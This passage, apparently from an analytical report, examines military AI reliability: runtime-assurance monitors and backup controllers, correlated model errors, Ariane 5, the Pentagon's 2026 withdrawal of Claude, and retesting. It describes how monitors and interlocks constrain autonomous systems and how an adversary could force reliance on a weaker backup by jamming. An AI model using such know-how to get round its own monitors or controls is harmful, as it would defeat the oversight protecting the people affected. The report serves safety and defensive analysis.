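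In a third arrangement, runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler one when the vehicle approaches a limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the classic form, Simplex, which pairs a high-performance controller with a baseline controller that engineers have verified. The backup is simpler because engineers can thoroughly check a simple manoeuvre, but not every response of a large neural network.

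Military jets already use something similar. Their ground-collision avoidance systems track the terrain and the flight path, and if a crash is coming, they roll the wings level and pull the aircraft up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a gentler version on a modified F-16 of the US Air Force. The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if it started a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight. The current state counts as safe if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the manoeuvre and end in a state it can hold. As the margin shrinks, the computer blends the two commands, in effect flying

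(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ rises from 0 to 1. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

This works because a computer can measure altitude and calculate a flight path. No simple formula can verify that an object is a tank, so target recognition has no verified baseline to fall back on. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that such monitors mainly protect the vehicle itself, for example from collisions. A missile that stays within its flight limits could therefore still hit an ambulance.

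A monitor can repeat the main controller's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera or map, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the results of their actions.

### Switches, versions and leftover permissions

A machine that changes mode without warning can endanger the people around it. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of a Californian harbour when the drone boat's autonomy software, which was supposed to be off, came on. The software was set to keep the drone boat 80 metres from every other object, so the drone boat sped away while still tied to the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Katrina Manson describes the accident in her book on Project Maven, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), and writes that an operator on the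 dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock.

In a statement reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command". It did not answer when asked whether a person or a fault had sent the command. A source quoted in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters story, blamed both software failures and human error. The accident did not involve a backup model, but a system that switches to one without telling the crew could mislead them in the same way. Suppose a model on the ground checks that a tracked object is still a truck, while the onboard backup only follows a patch of pixels. A pilot who does not know about the switch will keep relying on the ground model's check after it has stopped.

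Crews can also be wrong about which version they have, because updates rarely reach every weapon at once. If 90% of a fleet has the new model, a random group of ten drones has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being fully up to date. A briefing on the new model's behaviour would be wrong for at least one drone in most groups. Voting also becomes less reliable, since an old and a new version may disagree even when neither is faulty.

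Even a backup with the latest weights may have old settings. When targets become rarer, a crew might reduce false alarms by raising the confidence needed for an alarm from 50% to 80%, but only on the main model. The false alarms would return when the backup takes over. An old target list could do more harm. If farmers now drive a truck that is listed as a military vehicle, developers might remove it from the main model's list but forget to update the backup's.

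A model can also keep permissions it no longer needs. A team might stop using a model to select targets but keep it for navigation, and leave its old connection to the steering in place. The nearest public case in a weapon involved cables rather than AI. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. The Indian Air Force later told a court that the missile's combat connectors "remained connected to the junction box" (Negi, 2024, *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*). The commander of a road convoy had not made sure that crews disconnected the missiles before moving them (The Defence Space, *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*). An official inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedure (Kadidal, 2022).

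An enemy may be able to choose when the backup runs. If a drone switches to its onboard model whenever it loses its link, an enemy who has captured one of these drones can look for camouflage that defeats the backup, paint it on vehicles and then jam the link. The drone will then rely on the backup, however good the main model is. A failed update can have a similar result if the device automatically restores an earlier version, along with the flaw that the update was supposed to fix. No public report appears to describe either failure in a fielded weapon.

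### Two models that miss the same targets

Suppose two models each miss 5% of targets. If their misses are independent, both miss the same target 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But snow or unfamiliar camouflage can defeat both at once, which makes it a common-cause failure. If each of n models misses a share p of targets, and a share c of those misses has a cause that affects all the models together, then all of them miss about

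cp + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

of the targets. The table gives the results for p = 5%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two models both miss | Three models all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 60% | 3.04% | 3.00% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

If 60% of each model's misses come from a common cause, both models miss about 30 of every 1,000 targets, compared with two or three if their misses were independent. A third model hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the common cause. Even at 20%, both models miss more than four times as many targets as independent ones would.

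A backup protects only against failures it doesn't share with the main model. An exact copy on a second chip helps if the first chip breaks, but if the main model makes errors in snow, the copy will make the same ones.

### The first flight of Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. It had two guidance units to measure its movements, one active and one on hot standby. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the two units had identical hardware and software, and that the software was nearly the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

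The reused software included a function that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they halted it in the last seconds. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

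One number in this function grew with the rocket's horizontal speed, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. After about 37 seconds the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16 bits could hold. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit shut down first and the active unit followed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

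The engineers had planned for random hardware failures, where shutting down the faulty unit makes sense because the other is probably fine. On this flight, the hardware in both units was working, and the software shut them down for the same reason. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error but left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They never tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, although the Board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the failure.

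Ariane's software contained no learned model, and a learned model would fail differently. A vehicle detector that processes images of snow for the first time would keep producing answers, often with high confidence, instead of shutting down, so a flight computer might never switch to the backup. But two copies of the same detector make the same mistake when given the same image, much as Ariane's two guidance units did.

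### Do separately built systems fail separately?

Engineers had long hoped to avoid such failures by having separate teams write the main program and the backup. Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 students at two universities, who each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program passed 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

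Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, often in the same difficult parts of the geometry. For example, more than one student checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions are less reliable than the theory predicts, though they could still be useful.

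In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote the programs instead of students. The agents' 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected, even across different programming languages and different companies' models. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131. Without one bad program, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the benefit of voting was protection against choosing that program.

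An army would struggle to show by testing that its own two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below about one in a million would take three million random tests without a joint failure, and no army has that many labelled pictures of enemy tanks in their latest camouflage.

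For drones, the closest measurements come from Nagao and Machida, who ran object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One small YOLO model was wrong on about 19% of objects, counting both misses and false detections. When they paired it with an older YOLO model, both were wrong on about 16%. Giving the same model a second camera 30 centimetres to the side gave about the same result. When they paired it with a detector of a different design, both were wrong on only about 8%. If the errors had been independent, the figure for these pairs would have been roughly 3% or 4%. These results are a best case, because no real voting rule can always pick the right answer when the models disagree. Still, they are a good reason not to use an old version of the main model as the only backup for target recognition.

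Language models share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Even when made by different companies, more accurate models shared more of their errors. Replacing both of a weapon's models with more accurate ones might therefore reduce errors but make the two models more likely to share those that remain.

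If the errors of N models have an average correlation of r, averaging their estimates is about as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 models worth about 1.65 independent ones.

A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. *FailBench* (2026) found less overlap in errors among models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. On average, when at least one of two models got a case wrong, both did only 28% of the time. Yet a vote among the three best models scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one. These tasks are very different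 from spotting tanks, so the numbers do not carry over to drones, but they are a reason not to count each added model as an independent check.

### Safeguards and their costs

Engineers can limit a backup to the connections its job requires, a principle called least authority. A backup for visual navigation has to send positions to the autopilot, but it needs no connection to the fuse. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the European Space Agency's list of lessons from Ariane, includes a stricter rule that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed. The drawback is that a backup limited to one job cannot take over others. If the recognition software fails on a drone whose only backup is for navigation, the drone has to turn around or come down with its warhead still on board.

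An interlock sits outside the model and blocks an action unless set conditions are met, no matter which model is active or how confident it is. After the towing accident, the Navy's drone boats received a physical button to block accidental commands. Some interlocks depend on sensors, which can fail. If a weapon may strike only inside a certain area and jamming prevents it from determining its position, it must follow a preset rule that either lets it strike anywhere or stops it from striking at all.

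Monitors also intervene when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks the flight 30 times a second makes 18,000 checks in a ten-minute flight. If one check in a million wrongly triggers an abort, and these errors are independent, the monitor will wrongly abort about 1.8% of such flights. Singletary and colleagues designed their gradual blending partly because abrupt, overcautious interventions can stop an aircraft from completing its task.

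An expiry date makes a model stop working unless someone renews it, so armies would at least have to review their stored models. A time limit would have suited the Patriot's clock error, but a detector could still fail the first time it encounters snow, even if it was renewed the day before. A strict date could also disable the drones of a besieged unit that cannot receive updates. Letting only the permission to select targets expire would be safer, because the drone could still navigate and steer towards a target chosen by a person.

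A device can store the lowest version number it will accept, which prevents a return to an older signed version with a known flaw. The same rule can block a needed return to the older version when the newest one is faulty, as with the YFQ-42A's new autopilot. The developer can sign the old version again under a higher number, but each weapon must then receive that file before it can go back.

The Navy's boats now display their current mode prominently, and a drone pilot's screen could likewise name the active model and its version. This would be easy to add and would prevent some of the confusion caused by a switch the pilot isn't told about. But an onboard backup often takes over because the link has failed, which also stops the pilot's screen from updating, so any limits on that backup have to be set before launch.

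Physical disconnection is the most dependable safeguard because software cannot reverse it. But a disconnected model cannot take over in an emergency, so disconnection suits retired models better than backups. It also depends on people doing it, and India's missile crews failed to disconnect the BrahMos connectors as they were supposed to.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many safeguards work by switching something off when there is trouble, which helps only if the machine is safe when it stops. During a Navy exercise in May 2025, drone boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that relays press reports. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. TRT World reports that another drone boat stalled in a later test that summer, and while officials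 were trying to fix its software, a second boat hit it and flew over its deck.

Aircraft are even less able to stop safely. A drone that shuts down in flight falls on whatever is below, possibly with a live warhead. For an air defence missile, not launching may be the worst response, because it leaves the people the missile protects exposed, as the soldiers at Dhahran were. An attack drone, however, can usually break off when its target is uncertain. Its crew can try again later, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle.

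The right response can also differ between components of the same weapon. After the loss of Ariane 5, the Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. This is good advice for a guidance unit, because a rocket is lost without guidance, and it probably suits a drone's backup navigation too. But it would be a bad rule for a backup that recognises targets, because its best guess at a target may be a civilian car.

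## How hard is it to remove a model that a military depends on?

In 2026 the Pentagon took just over seven months to withdraw Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. This is the best-documented removal of an AI model from military use. It was an easy case in one respect, because Claude ran on networked computers rather than inside weapons.

### The dispute and the deadline

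The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits over the withdrawal, describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it believed Claude could not do reliably. The department held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

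On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. The war with Iran began the next day.

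In March, one contractor told Reuters, in a story carried by Military Times, that recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

The department's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline, which fell around 1 September, and the department missed it. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said the move was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was 220 days after the original order and 39 days after the six months ran out.

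The move was late, but it was much faster than Saunders had estimated. The department may have approved other models in parallel or shortened the certification. It does not appear to have published which tests the replacements passed, so the speed of the move is not evidence that they are ready for the same work.

### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael said in September that all work on Maven, the military's main targeting system, had moved to other models "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran. They said it was embedded in Maven, where it helped identify potential targets and officials used it to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

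The two accounts may not fully contradict each other, since the BBC does not date the last use of Claude inside Maven. The late use could have been in the 10% of work that Michael said had not yet moved. Palantir, which built Maven, could also have switched most users to another model while some older workflows still called Claude. Michael had an interest in showing that the department could manage without Anthropic. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some had left the government. But the Pentagon did not announce that the use had ended until after the BBC asked about it, which makes the late use more believable.

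The 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If he meant systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used.

Even the October statement may be too broad. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, such as cyber defence. The California ruling cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Michael has described Mythos as a separate matter.

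### Why removal took months

Cutting off access to a model can be quick. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Both agencies probably depended on Claude less than the Pentagon, where people had built much of their daily work around it.

Maven, for example, used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and a workflow is a series of automated steps, where one step may use the model's answer from the step before. A different model may answer the same prompt in another format or leave out a detail the next step needs. If each of ten prompts has a 95% chance of working unchanged with the new model, the whole series has about a 60% chance. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir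 would have to rebuild parts of Maven's software.

The replacements then needed approval for classified networks. Claude had been the first AI model to receive it, so in March the military had no equally established alternative.

Many users also did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Elsewhere, staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

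These preferences may not have lasted. Michael said that by September, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. A contractor complained in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, but it may have improved since. Neither Michael nor the contractor offered test results.

The war made delays easier to justify, because analysts who replaced Claude in March would have had to learn a new tool while using it to prepare real strikes, and an unfamiliar model's mistakes are harder to notice. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

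Contractors also had to deal with software and documents that Claude had helped write and that were already part of their products. In a court brief, their trade associations said contractors had no clear guidance on what to do about this work. Switching off a model does not remove the code it has written, and a company that has no record of which code the model wrote may be unable to find it.

### The court rulings

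Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not do this. A deployed copy of Claude is static, and the company cannot see, alter or shut it down. Anthropic can update Claude only by training a replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they approve it.

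On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied instead on the company's control over training. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The dissenting judge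 thought the law covered deliberate subversion rather than a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms.

The court's argument about fixed copies applies to any commercial model. A fixed copy is safe from later changes by the supplier, but it becomes a legacy model. If an army accepts updates instead, it must trust the supplier or test each update itself.

The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

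A victory in court would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. In October, Michael ruled out Anthropic's return, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), and in November he still called the company a supply chain risk. Trump, however, met Anthropic's chief executive twice around the end of September and publicly praised him. No public report appears to describe Claude returning to the Pentagon's military work.

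### New models within 30 days

Seven weeks before the order to remove Claude, the Department of War (2026) had set a much faster pace for deploying new models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January, calls for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It makes suppliers' ability to meet this target a main criterion in future purchases. It also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", the demand that led to the break with Anthropic.

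The gap between 30 days and 220 shows how far the department was from being able to exchange one model for another at will, though the two figures are not entirely comparable. The 30-day aim mostly concerns new versions from suppliers already under contract, for which existing prompts and security approvals may largely carry over, while withdrawing Claude meant changing suppliers. To make replacement easier, the strategy proposes modular design, with documented connections that let another company replace a part without the main contractor's help. This would make it easier to connect a new model to Maven, but developers would still have to check every prompt.

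Faster approval keeps newer models in service. If a developer releases a model every R days and approval takes T days, the model in service is on average T + R/2 days old. With a release every 60 days, cutting approval from 180 days to 30 reduces the average age from 210 days to 60. When models improve as quickly as they did in 2026, those five months can make a large difference to the quality of the work.

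A faster schedule leaves less time to find rare errors. Suppose reviewers can check 100 of a model's answers a day, and a serious error occurs once in 10,000 answers. They would have a 26% chance of seeing the error within 30 days and an 83% chance within 180 days. More reviewers or automated checks could make up some of the difference, but the strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law. The memorandum states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as intended.

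That judgement is reasonable for a model that drafts reports or helps programmers, because people can usually find and correct its mistakes. It is much weaker for a model that helps choose targets, where a single error can kill people, yet the memorandum sets the same 30-day aim for both. Testing new targeting models for longer while the older model stays in service would sacrifice some quality for safety.

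Replacing models frequently does at least give a team practice that a slow schedule doesn't. A team that changes models every two months has to keep its prompts documented and its tests ready to run. If the Pentagon's developers had worked that way, they might have removed Claude sooner.

### One supplier or several

Michael said the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model could also have fallen behind its competitors. The department has since signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others.

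A second supplier helps most if users have already run their work on its model. A contract alone saves negotiating time, but the department still has to do the rebuilding and testing. Keeping the alternative ready takes continuous effort. If three suppliers each release six models a year, and the department tests every model on 20 workflows, it has to run 360 rounds of tests a year, compared with 120 for one supplier. It also has to record which version produced which answer, or investigators may be unable to trace a mistake.

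Different suppliers may also impose similar limits or make similar errors. The dissenting judge in Washington warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. That risk makes another refusal less likely, but it also gives suppliers less incentive to say that their models are unfit for a task. For work as important as Maven's, two well-tested suppliers are probably better than either one supplier or four that nobody has time to test.

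### Removing a model from munitions

An administrator can switch off a model on a server for every user at once and check the server's records to see whether anyone is still calling it. Technicians have to update munitions one at a time. If each update took 20 minutes, ten teams working eight hours a day would need about six weeks to update 10,000 munitions. They would also need time to locate the crates, some of which may be with front-line units or allies, and to test the new model in flight.

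Designers could add a remote command that disables the model, but a munition in storage is normally switched off and would not receive it. An enemy might also try to forge the command. Leaving the command out prevents a supplier from using it to disable an army's missiles in a contract dispute, but makes it harder for the army to quickly withdraw a model in which researchers have just found a backdoor.

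Some of the obstacles that delayed the removal of Claude would matter less in a weapon. A vehicle detector has no prompts to rewrite. A replacement can fit the same connections, although engineers may have to readjust the tracker and the confidence threshold. Few soldiers would be as attached to a particular detector as programmers were to Claude Code.

Dependence during a war would matter more. Analysts who lost Claude could go back to Excel, but a drone that needs its model for terminal guidance may be useless without it once jamming cuts the link to its operator. A commander who learns of a fault during a campaign may therefore have to choose between firing weapons with a suspect model and having too few weapons. An army can make that choice less likely by keeping part of its stock on a different model, but it would then have to maintain and test both.

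## When does a reused or updated model need testing again?

An army that replaces a model, or moves an unchanged one to another camera, chip or region, has to decide how much of the old test record still applies. Repeating every test would delay useful weapons, but without any retesting, crews would be relying on results from a different system.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether engineers built a system as specified, and validation checks whether it is fit for its use. Suppose a contract calls for a detector that finds 90% of the trucks in an agreed set of pictures. A detector that finds 93% passes verification. If the pictures show trucks in the open and the enemy parks its trucks under nets, the same detector may fail validation. When an army reuses a model, the specification often stays the same while the use changes.

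The US Air Force has traditionally split its testing along similar lines, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested. Developmental testing checks a system against its contract and technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can use it to carry out a mission in conditions close to combat. Aircraft go through the two phases in order, but the study concluded that this sequence fails for AI because developers have to keep retraining models after they enter service.

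### What a test result covers

A test result applies to the specific combination of model, sensor, computer, task and place that was tested. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate a model together with the rest of the system and its operators, and to consider how compressing the model or converting it to another platform affects it. The National Academies note that even an update to a sensor's software can change the data a model receives.

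Three versions of a detector, four cameras and two chips make 24 combinations. A team that can test only six of them has to judge which results apply to the other 18. Reusing the same training data does not guarantee that results will carry over, because training involves chance. According to the manual, several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

Testers of ordinary weapons fill such gaps by estimating performance between the points they have tested. A gun that is accurate at 400 and 600 metres is almost certainly accurate at 500. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this can fail for learned models because a tiny change in the input may sharply change the output. An aircraft's behaviour also changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics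 where to expect the change. They usually have no theory that predicts where a learned model's weak points are, so standard test plans tend to make the model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook suggests adding tests that search for the worst cases, using each result to choose the next test.

### An update that fixes seven errors and adds three

Suppose an old detector is wrong on 10 of 100 test images and a new one is wrong on 6, but the old one got 3 of those 6 right.

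| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87 | 3 |
| Old model wrong | 7 | 3 |

The accuracy figures, 90% and 94%, don't show the three new errors. They also make the improvement look more certain than it is. On only ten images, one model is right and the other is wrong, and the new model is right on seven of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 34% of the time.

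New errors matter more when a person checks the output. An operator may have learned that the old detector confuses tractors with trucks at dusk, and so check those detections twice. Suppose the old detector makes ten errors and she catches nine. An update reduces the errors to six, three of them new. She may catch the three old errors but miss all the new ones, because they occur where she has learned to trust the software. Three errors then get through instead of one.

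*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update that improves a model can make a person and the model perform worse together. On three high-stakes classification tasks, ordinary retraining did not keep new models consistent with what users had learned about the old ones. Penalising new errors during retraining reduced the problem, but it can lower overall accuracy. No comparable measurement of weapon crews appears to be public. The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI work together, and recommended assessing users' trust before and after a system enters service.

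### How much do clean trials prove?

If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. Testers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate under one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

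In the Ukrainian defence ministry's September test of guidance modules, each manufacturer had three attempts. Under the exact formula, even three hits out of three would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

The trials also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they show the same vehicle in the same light, they may provide little more evidence than one trial. The result holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. Three thousand summer trials without a failure do not support any claim about the failure rate in snow, and they do not replace a scan for backdoors.

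### Regression tests and simulation

The easiest way to check an update is a regression test, in which developers run the old tests again on the new model. They should compare the old and new models' answers image by image and condition by condition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test images show snow, and an update removes 40 errors elsewhere but adds 20 in snow. The overall error rate falls by two percentage points, while the error rate in snow rises by 40 points. The National Academies advise checking a retrained model under both the old conditions and the newly observed ones.

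A computer can run the old and new versions of a model on a large archive overnight, so people need to check only the images on which their answers differ. However, developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test may fit it to that test. The Pentagon's manual therefore calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see and that grows over time.

Stored images also don't react to the model. In flight, a drone's steering determines what its camera sees next, so a slightly different answer in one frame can lead to a different flight. A simulator can reproduce this loop and run thousands of attacks without destroying a drone. It also lets testers search automatically for failures, but according to the 2025 guidebook, the tools for this assume an accredited simulator, meaning one that officials have accepted as realistic enough for the job. A simulator that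 leaves out dirt on the lens can't reveal a failure caused by dirt. Testers need some real flights to check the simulator, and more whenever the camera changes.

### Field trials and monitoring

Field trials test the whole weapon with real crews, weather and jamming, but they are expensive. If every trial used up a $500 drone, 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 million in drones alone. With a $2 million missile, they would cost $6 billion. Armies therefore run few missile trials and also rely on other evidence.

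Field trials are still hard to replace. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a model may not reflect how well the system performs in operations. It also recommends broadening test-safety policies, because failed tests of uncrewed and crewed vehicles pose different risks to human life. Rules that account for this difference could make more trials affordable.

The National Academies wanted testing to continue throughout a model's service. Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, called continuous operational testing of systems with AI "not executable" in the presentation *Test Design Policies and Practices*, and placed AI regression tests in the follow-on testing after a system's first operational tests. Recording equipment on fielded systems could supply some of the missing evidence. But the Academies found that many commercial monitoring tools are designed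 for a constant, fast data connection, which frontline units rarely have. A one-way attack drone also destroys its recorder on impact, so its makers have only the data it transmitted before then.

### Mathematical proof

For some networks, engineers can prove a limit on the worst error instead of looking for it by testing sample inputs. A neuron, a small calculating unit in the network, might compute max(0, 2a − b) from two inputs. If a is between 0.4 and 0.5 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must be between 0.6 and 0.9. A program can calculate such ranges through every layer and sometimes prove that no input within the starting ranges changes the model's answer.

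The ranges tend to widen at each layer, so in a large network the final range is often too wide to prove anything. The computing time for more exact methods grows very quickly with the size of the network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks that help drones avoid collisions, but each had only 300 neurons, far fewer than a vehicle detector has.

A proof also covers only the inputs that engineers can describe. They can specify "every picture that differs from this one by at most 1% in each pixel", but not the set of all pictures that show a tank. Proof is therefore better suited to a small steering network, whose inputs are speeds and angles, than to target recognition. A proof holds for one exact set of weights, so an update requires a new proof.

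### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Pentagon's version is the "assurance case". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, describes it as the emerging standard for approving military AI.

Developers can use a good safety case to identify which tests an update has invalidated. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its drone will not strike outside a marked area. The safety case might rest on two pieces of evidence: an interlock blocks the warhead outside the area, and the drone's position is never wrong by more than 50 metres. Both remain valid if developers replace the target-recognition model, because neither depends on it. But if they replace the visual navigation model, the 50-metre limit needs new tests, and the claim is unsupported until then.

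A bad safety case can hide a danger. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service was safe. Developers could easily make the same assumption about a legacy model with a good record.

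According to Courtney, each US service also sets its own threshold for how much evidence is enough, and one service's certification carries no formal weight with another. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force aircraft-engine monitoring model for ship turbines, its testers would start from scratch. Some of that repetition is justified, because a turbine at sea is a different configuration. But ignoring all the Air Force's results wastes evidence about the parts that have not changed.

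### American testing since 2023

The National Academies studied the Air Force's AI testing at an early stage. They found that the Air Force tested AI case by case, without a standard, repeatable process, and that the Pentagon's test office had not yet published formal guidance. Project Maven's models had been added to existing Air Force intelligence systems outside the usual acquisition process. The National Academies recommended giving a senior official authority over AI testing and setting up a programme in which specialists attack models to find their weaknesses.

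Written guidance has improved since then. The Pentagon's manual took effect in December 2024, the guidebook on AI followed in February 2025, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out that September. But the manual excludes generative AI, so it does not cover the language models in Maven. Congress has ordered a Pentagon team to write standards for assessing AI models, but Courtney expects the team's framework only by June 2027.

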